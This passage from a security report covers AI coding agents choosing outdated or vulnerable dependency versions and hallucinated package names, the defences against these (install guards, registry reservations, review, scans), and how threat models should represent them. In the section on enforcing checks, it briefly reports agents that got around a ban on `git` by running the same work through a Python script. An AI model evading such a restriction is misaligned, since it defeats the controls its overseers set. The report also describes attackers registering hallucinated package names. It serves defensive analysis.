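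A tool could keep most of the convenience and avoid some of these problems by making the replacement and then reporting it to both the agent and the user.

### Guards at install time

An install guard checks packages as the package manager downloads them. Socket Firewall, for example, runs when a developer types `sfw` before a command, as in `sfw npm install`. It routes all the command's downloads through a temporary proxy and checks each package before the installer receives it. This covers transitive dependencies, which never appear in the manifest that YUL reads.

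The guards block some risks but only warn or ask about others. According to Socket's documentation, the free version of Socket Firewall blocks confirmed malware, only warns about threats that AI has detected, and does not support private registries. The guard from Datadog Security Labs blocks known malware but asks the user whether to go ahead with a package that has a known flaw, which offers no protection if an agent is allowed to answer.

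A guard also has to be running when the agent installs something. Socket Firewall's free version does nothing if the agent leaves out the `sfw` prefix. Aikido's Safe Chain redefines commands such as `npm` in the user's terminal, so no prefix is needed. But these definitions take effect only after the terminal is restarted, and a shell that a harness starts in the background may not load them. Replit's *Package Firewall* is more dependable in this respect because the platform turns it on by default and sends install commands from users and agents through it.

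None of this stops stale versions, since the guards accept any old release that their databases do not flag. If an agent invents a package name, the install fails unless somebody has registered that name. If somebody has, the guard must recognise the package as malicious. A new package may not be in any malware database yet, so Aikido also applies a minimum age. That would stop an agent from installing a package registered yesterday, but an attacker can register the name early and wait. Npm and pip now offer age limits too, though AWS notes that these do not apply to pinned versions or installs from a lockfile.

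A guard could also check for suspicious metadata, such as a very short release history. Raj and Sahu tried this with ten prompts that named made-up packages. Llama 3.1 8B proposed only one of these names unchanged, `ultrarag`, and their detector flagged it. When asked for `hyperfaiss`, the model suggested `faiss`, the abandoned package mentioned earlier, and the detector flagged that too. A metadata check can therefore flag some real packages that are the wrong choice, which an existence check cannot do.

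### Reserving names at the registry

Registries can protect everyone at once by making an invented package name unavailable for registration. Npm's placeholders block names that once hosted malware in the same way, and Chen's team blocked one name by keeping it after their download experiment.

The type of placeholder affects how soon an agent can notice its mistake. Participants in a forum thread on *PEP 752*, a proposal for reserved namespaces on PyPI, concluded that a reserved name without a release gives the same "not found" response as a name that nobody owns. The install then fails, and the agent can correct itself. If the placeholder contains an empty release, the install succeeds, and the agent may not notice the mistake until it tries to use the package.

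Registries can't reserve every name that a model might invent, but reserving a short list would cover many cases, because the names that all five models in Churilov's study invented came up so often. Future models may invent different names, so registries would have to update the list.

Volunteers have also tried registering likely package names before attackers can. In the forum thread *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a developer describes doing this with names that begin with `mcp-`. One reply recommends asking PyPI's administrators to prohibit the names instead, which would avoid making users depend on the security and good intentions of strangers.

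Registries can also remove suspicious packages after upload, but only if they find them. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) describes a campaign in which new accounts created 1,525 empty projects. The administrators learned of it from a user who said Claude Sonnet 4 had recommended a project that did not exist. The projects contained no malware, but PyPI suspects they may have been a rehearsal for a later attack.

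### Review, update bots and later scans

An agent has usually installed the new packages and tested the code by the time it opens a pull request. Review can still keep a bad dependency out of the project, but it comes too late to protect the developer's machine from malware.

Automatic screening at this stage would catch many vulnerable versions. Singla, Amusuo and colleagues (2026) recommend it in *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates*, based on the pull requests described earlier. They counted only flaws that were public before each pull request, so a scanner with the same database could have flagged every vulnerable version they found, though many would have been hard to fix.

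A human reviewer can notice that a real package is the wrong one for the job, which most automated checks miss. Berkeley Lab advises its developers to confirm, before installing a package, that it matches the intended project and has plausible maintainers and a plausible download history. It also tells them to review changes to lockfiles like any other code. These checks take time, and as the merge records showed, agents' pull requests are often merged without review by a second person.

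Update bots such as Dependabot and Renovate check for outdated dependencies after a developer has pushed them to the repository. Sharma and colleagues cite a study by Mirhosseini and Parnin in which projects with these bots upgraded dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without them. The bots correct stale and vulnerable versions, whether a person or an agent chose them, but they cannot detect that a package name was invented. If an attacker has registered that name, a bot may propose updating to the attacker's newest release.

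Some scanners compare a finished project's dependencies with vulnerability databases. Wang and colleagues recommend pip-audit for Python, but note that such tools find a bad version only after it is in the manifest. The delay matters much more for malware than for a known flaw, because malware may already have run during installation.

Unlike every earlier check, repeated scans can detect flaws disclosed after the agent chose a version. A version that passed YUL on Monday may have a new advisory by Friday.

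The table shows how the checks handle each of the four errors. "Already run" means code from the bad package that may have run before the check acts.

| Check | Stale version | Known-vulnerable version | Non-existent version | Hallucinated name | Already run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | May help if they make the agent use the package manager | Safety wording had little or no benefit | Untested | Untested | Nothing |
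| Supplied versions or names | Helps for listed packages | Large reduction, but not to zero | Helps for listed packages | Mixed results in small models | Nothing |
| YUL | Catches it in the formats it reads | Only if the latest release fixes the flaw | Catches exact pins in the formats it reads | Catches unregistered names in manifests | Nothing from a blocked manifest |
| Atuin | Only if the version has a known risk | Replaces it, with no published success rate | No published test | Replaces names it recognises, with no published success rate | Nothing from a blocked or corrected package |
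| Install guard | Misses it | Some guards warn or block | Install fails anyway | Only if somebody has registered it and the guard flags the package | Nothing from a blocked package |
| Reserved names | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops outsiders from registering listed names | Nothing |
| Pull request review | If someone checks for newer releases | Advisory screening catches it | A test install catches it | A careful reviewer may notice it | Installation and test code |
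| Update bot | Proposes a newer release | Proposes a fix if one exists | Not designed for this | Misses it | Installation, test and possibly live code |
| Later scan | Only if it checks for newer releases | Catches it, including newly disclosed flaws | Not designed for this | Only if the database lists the package as malware | Installation, test and possibly live code |

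## How should a threat model represent a failure that no attacker caused?

A threat model is a written account of how a system could come to harm and what its owners will do about it. When the harm could come from an agent's mistake, it is better to start with the mistake, then record who could exploit it and which check acts before they do. Many threat models start with an attacker's first move, which works badly here because the mistake comes first and an attacker may never turn up.

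### What a threat model records

A typical threat model lists assets, the things worth protecting, and actors, the people who might damage them, along with what each actor can do. It also marks trust boundaries, where one part of a system relies on what another part sends it, and names the controls that reduce each risk. For the Django website described earlier, the assets would include the customer database and the passwords on the developer's machine. One actor might be a criminal who can publish packages on PyPI. A trust boundary lies between PyPI and the project, and a malware scanner could serve as a control there.

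Suppose the site's developers start by asking what this criminal could do. They would probably think of hijacking Django, publishing a package with a misspelled name, or planting instructions in a README. None of these explains why an agent would write `django==4.2.7` from memory. The developers may also think of someone exploiting a known flaw in the live site. That suggests patching the site after launch, even though a check could have rejected the version before the agent installed it.

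Invented package names fit this approach a little better, because an attacker registers the name. But the threat model would still need to include how often the agent invents names, since that determines whether registering one is worth the effort.

### Models that include the agent's own choices

Gumbley and Ryan describe problems that start when a compromised tool server, rules file or dependency feeds instructions to the agent. They advise teams to include coding assistants in their threat models and warn against relying on them too much, but they do not list the risk of an agent choosing the wrong package by mistake.

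Chen defines two threats, attacks through outdated components and attacks through invented names. Each combines a model's tendency with an attacker's action, so the definitions cover the agent's choices only when somebody exploits them.

Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) present a broader model in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of 142 studies on building software by describing it to an AI system. One of the model's five classes of adversary is the "compromised agent", which includes an agent whose "own generation and decision-making are unreliable", so the model covers mistakes that nobody provoked. Calling such an agent an adversary is misleading, though, because it has no goal, and a team that looks for signs of manipulation will find none.

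The survey's supply chain class contains two threats, hallucinated packages and tampering with build pipelines. Neither covers an outdated version of a real package. But Jha and colleagues write that attackers "only need to find and exploit the resulting weaknesses" in insecure code, and the same is true of an outdated dependency.

*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) lists mistakes and hallucinations separately from prompt injection and from agents that act on their own bad intentions. In every case, it treats the agent, any instructions injected into it, and the code it writes as untrusted. A team that does this doesn't need to know why the agent made a bad choice in order to stop it.

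### OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and SLSA

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), this list covers models that serve as components of an application, while the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, covers models that act, with tools and memory. A coding agent belongs mainly under the agentic list, but the LLM list better describes the mistakes it makes without an attacker's involvement.

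That description is in the LLM list's entry on Misinformation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the entry covers wrong or unsupported output that seems credible enough to influence a person, an automated workflow or an agent's action. This definition doesn't require an attacker. The Japanese translation of the 2025 edition, *LLM09:2025 誤情報 (Misinformation)*, gives the example of a model that suggests insecure or non-existent code libraries.

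Two other entries in the LLM list are relevant. Excessive Agency covers damaging actions that result from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, and one of its causes is too much autonomy. Supply Chain includes slopsquatting, according to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*. A team would need all three entries to trace how a package name invented by the model leads to a stranger's code on the team's machine.

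The agentic list has its own supply chain entry, ASI04. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces it with the poisoning of components that agents load as they run. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI04 Explained* describes the entry as covering tools, data sources, connectors and dependencies that are compromised, malicious or impersonated. Django 4.2.7 does not fit this description, because it is a genuine release that its maintainers published in good faith.

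The 2026 LLM list also offers some evidence that security teams underrate failures without an attacker. Three quarters of the ranking came from a vote among practitioners and the rest from 6,639 recorded incidents. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. Mend.io, a company that sells tools for checking AI-written code, concludes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the most expensive failures have no attacker in them. The figures it gives don't support this because they count incidents, not costs. They also don't show how many of the incidents involved a bad dependency.

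MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It includes finding names that a model hallucinates and publishing something under them, so it covers the attacker's side of slopsquatting. An agent's outdated pin does not fit naturally in the catalogue because it is not an attacker's technique.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) helps users verify where a package came from and how its publisher built it. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) groups it with software integrity standards. A package can have a perfect record of its origin and still be a bad choice. A genuine copy of Django 4.2.7 still has that version's flaw, and an attacker could build a malicious package openly and document every step.

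| Model or framework | Outdated or vulnerable version chosen by the agent | Invented package name |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbley and Ryan | Not listed | Not listed |
| Chen | Included, with an attacker who exploits it | Included, with an attacker who registers it |
| Jha and colleagues | Not in the supply chain class | Included |
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | Fits Misinformation | Fits Misinformation, and Supply Chain once an attacker registers it |
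| OWASP agentic list, ASI04 | Outside the entry if the release is genuine | Fits once the name leads to a malicious package |
| MITRE ATLAS | No natural place | Included from the attacker's side |
| SLSA | Verifies a package's origin, not the choice | Verifies a package's origin, not the choice |

### The agent's choice as untrusted input

A team can treat an agent's choice of package as untrusted input to the package manager, just as a well-built website checks what visitors type into a form without first deciding whether the visitors are malicious. The check works equally well whether `django==4.2.7` came from the model's memory or from a README that an attacker planted.

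Jha and colleagues place a trust boundary between the agent and the outside packages it uses, where the agent relies on the registry to behave as expected. In the Django example, the agent requests version 4.2.7 and the registry correctly supplies it, but the request itself is wrong. The team therefore has to check what crosses the boundary in both directions.

A second boundary lies between the finished project and the live site. Vyskočil and colleagues run the agent in a container, which limits what a malicious package can reach on the developer's machine during installation. The container doesn't prevent an outdated version of Django from going live with the finished project, so the development team needs to check dependencies again before release.

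Enforcing these checks by filtering the agent's commands is risky. Vyskočil and colleagues mention agents that got around a ban on the `git` command by doing the same work from a Python script. An agent could fetch packages in a similar way, so a check on the network connection to the registry is harder to avoid than a check on the text of each command.

Madatha argues that these controls should be ordinary, testable code, because one unpredictable component cannot reliably control another. This is right for checking whether a version exists or has a published flaw, since a lookup is easy and gives a definite answer. It is too strict as a general rule, because no lookup can determine whether `tabula` is the package the user wanted. A person or another model may notice that it is the wrong package, even though neither is reliable.

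### Filling in the model

For each kind of error, the threat model should list what triggers it, how likely it is, what it exposes, who could exploit it, when the package's code first runs, and which control acts before then. The first table covers all of these except the controls, which depend on how the team works. It also includes real packages that are wrong for the job.

| Error | Trigger | Measured likelihood | What it exposes | Who could exploit it | When its code first runs |
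|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale version | The agent writes a version from memory or needs an old one for compatibility | 29% and 39% of runs for two agents, from none on PyPI to all on GitHub Actions | Perhaps nothing yet, but later fixes may not reach the project | Nobody, unless the version has a flaw | At installation or first use |
| Known-vulnerable version | As above, with no check for advisories | 2.46% of the dependencies that agents added or updated in 2025 | The live application and its data | Anyone who can reach the flaw | At installation or first use, though the flaw usually matters only once the application is live |
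| Non-existent version | The agent guesses a number | About 11% of library uses when models answered from memory, with no rate for agents | The build, which fails | Only someone who can publish releases of that package | Never, while the version does not exist |
| Hallucinated package name | The agent knows no suitable package or confuses names | 3.6% to 5.0% of mentions from memory, and 0% to about 3% in small tests of agents | The machine that installs it, with any passwords and keys stored there | Whoever registers the name | At installation or first import, once somebody has registered the name |
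| Real but wrong package | The agent confuses two packages | No reliable rate | The same machine, and later the application | The package's owner, or someone who hijacks it | At installation or first import |

The likelihoods have different units, so a team should not rank the errors by comparing the percentages directly. The team should also update the rates when new measurements appear. Jha and colleagues surveyed work published up to August 2026, but the invented-name rates they quote, 5.2% and 21.7%, come from models released in 2023 and 2024.

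Two hypothetical teams build Python web applications and deploy them with GitHub Actions. The first team lets its agent work overnight in a container, install whatever it needs and open a pull request in the morning. On the second team, a developer approves each install command. Jha and colleagues would put the first agent at level 4 of their autonomy scale, where a person reviews only the result, and the second at level 3, where a person approves individual commands or risky steps.

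| Error | Control for the unattended team | Control for the team that approves installs | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale version | A hook rejects it unless the team has recorded an exception | The same hook, and the developer decides on exceptions | Versions in files that the hook cannot read |
| Known-vulnerable version | An advisory check blocks the install | The approval prompt shows the advisory | Flaws that become public later |
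| Non-existent version | The installer reports an error | The installer reports an error | A bad second guess, which needs the same checks |
| Hallucinated package name | The agent may install only packages on an approved list | The prompt shows the package's age and publisher, and the developer checks the project's own site | For the approving team, a convincing package that an attacker registered long ago |
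| Real but wrong package | The same approved list | The developer confirms that the package does the job | A wrong package that looks right or is already on the list |

The approved list prevents the unattended agent from installing an unfamiliar package before anyone has looked at it. When the agent needs a new package, it leaves a request for someone to review in the morning. This makes the agent less independent and therefore less useful, and Vyskočil and colleagues count the ability to install dependencies among the main benefits of unattended agents. The container should also hold as few passwords and keys as possible. One key is hard to remove because the agent needs it to reach its model provider. Vyskočil and colleagues conclude that this key must stay outside the container, hidden from the program that uses it.

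Suppose each team's agent adds or updates 480 dependencies a year. At the 2025 rate of 2.46%, about 12 of them would have a known vulnerability when the agent chose them. If the agent tried an invented name in 1% of cases, it would do so about five times a year, and by the earlier estimate the name would rarely belong to a malicious package. Vulnerable versions are therefore more frequent. But a single malicious package can steal every password on the machine within seconds, so the team should keep the row for malicious packages despite the low likelihood.

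Approving each install protects the second team less than it might expect. The command `pip install -r requirements.txt` names no packages, so the developer has to open the manifest to see what it will install. One approved package can bring in dozens of others. A GitHub Actions workflow doesn't need an install command on the developer's machine, so an outdated action never triggers a prompt. Both agents in Sharma and colleagues' experiment chose an old version of an action every time.

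Frequent prompts also wear people down. Vyskočil and colleagues expect most developers to switch to "allow all" eventually, though they present no measurements. Bloom Security's highest figure for a developer's computer was 350 agent-installed packages a month, which would require about 17 approvals every working day if each package needed its own. The team could ask the developer to approve only unfamiliar packages and let software check versions and advisories.

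### Developers make these mistakes too

Agents may not add anything that an ordinary threat model lacks, because people have always chosen old versions and mistyped package names. Chen concedes that targeted poisoning of package names "is not an entirely new threat". In the 2025 pull requests, agents chose known-vulnerable versions about one and a half times as often as humans did, a modest difference that may partly reflect different tasks. The remedies are also familiar, since an old version of Django needs the same upgrade whether an agent or a person chose it.

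One reply is that models repeat the same errors across many unrelated projects. Good data supports this: the models Wang and colleagues tested mostly chose the same version of `requests`, and all five models Churilov tested invented many of the same package names. However, these models had no tools, and nobody has measured how similar people's choices are when they copy from the same tutorials.

Shared instructions could spread errors further. Madatha examined 6,145 agent configuration files in public repositories and found that 10.1% were exact duplicates of files in unrelated repositories. In about three quarters of the matching pairs, the two files belonged to different organisations. One wrong package name in such a file could therefore reach agents at many companies, as `react-codeshift` did through copied skills. Madatha did not measure how often the copied files contain wrong package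 names.

It also matters that attackers can predict which names a model will invent. The main evidence is Spracklen and colleagues' repetition test, which nobody has rerun on current models. The same study gives a better reason to think existing defences are not enough. About 87% of the invented Python names were at least three character changes away from any real package, so a filter for small misspellings would have missed most of them. The filter would catch a larger share of the names shared by the models in Churilov's study, about half of which were one character away from a registered name.

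Agents also add dependencies that are already outdated. Sharma and colleagues' experiment clearly shows this for some ecosystems, but it had no human comparison, so it doesn't show that people do this less often.

The last reply is that agents install packages without anyone looking first. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Some harnesses allow it, and Soualhi and Suleiman found that agents' pull requests were much less likely to receive a human review, but a pull request comes after installation. There is no good figure for how many developers let agents install packages unattended.

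The objection therefore refutes the claim that agents have created a new kind of flaw, but it is a poor reason to leave their mistakes out of a threat model, which has to cover familiar risks too. If a team's threat model already includes a check of every dependency before installation, whoever chose it, the team may only need to update the likelihoods. If it relies on a developer noticing something odd, an unattended agent removes that control.

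### Who should own the risk

Responsibility should go to whoever can act before the code runs and has the information to act well. No single party meets both conditions for every error, so responsibility has to be divided.

The team that uses the agent should be responsible for the final decision. Only that team knows whether its application needs an old version, which passwords are on the machine and how much harm a break-in would do. It also chooses whether the agent may install packages unattended. A named person should approve exceptions and review them when a new advisory appears.

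This is a reasonable demand on professional developers, but much less so on people who cannot program and build applications by conversation. Jha and colleagues point out that these users may struggle to spot vulnerabilities in what they create. For them, the company that supplies the agent should provide the checks and turn them on by default.

Agent makers are well placed to do this for professionals too, because the harness handles every tool call and could look up each package before running the call. Leaving it to users' settings probably won't work. Madatha found that fewer than 1% of agent configuration files declared any limits on permissions, compared with 33% of GitHub Actions workflows. The figure is uncertain because the program that searched for these declarations was fragile, and some users may set limits elsewhere.

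Model developers can train models to look up versions and to report when they are uncertain about a package. This would reduce errors, but training data cannot include releases or advisories that appear after training. Mend.io argues that the company whose model wrote the code should not also supply the checker, because both could miss the same errors. Mend.io sells independent checks, so the argument suits its business. The argument has some force when the checker is another model, but little when it is a plain registry lookup.

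Registry operators can reserve invented package names and remove malware, but they can't take the same responsibility for old versions. Deleting all flawed releases would break projects that still depend on them, and the operators don't know which release suits a particular application. They could instead make release dates and advisories easy for agents to retrieve, so that the harness has reliable data to check.
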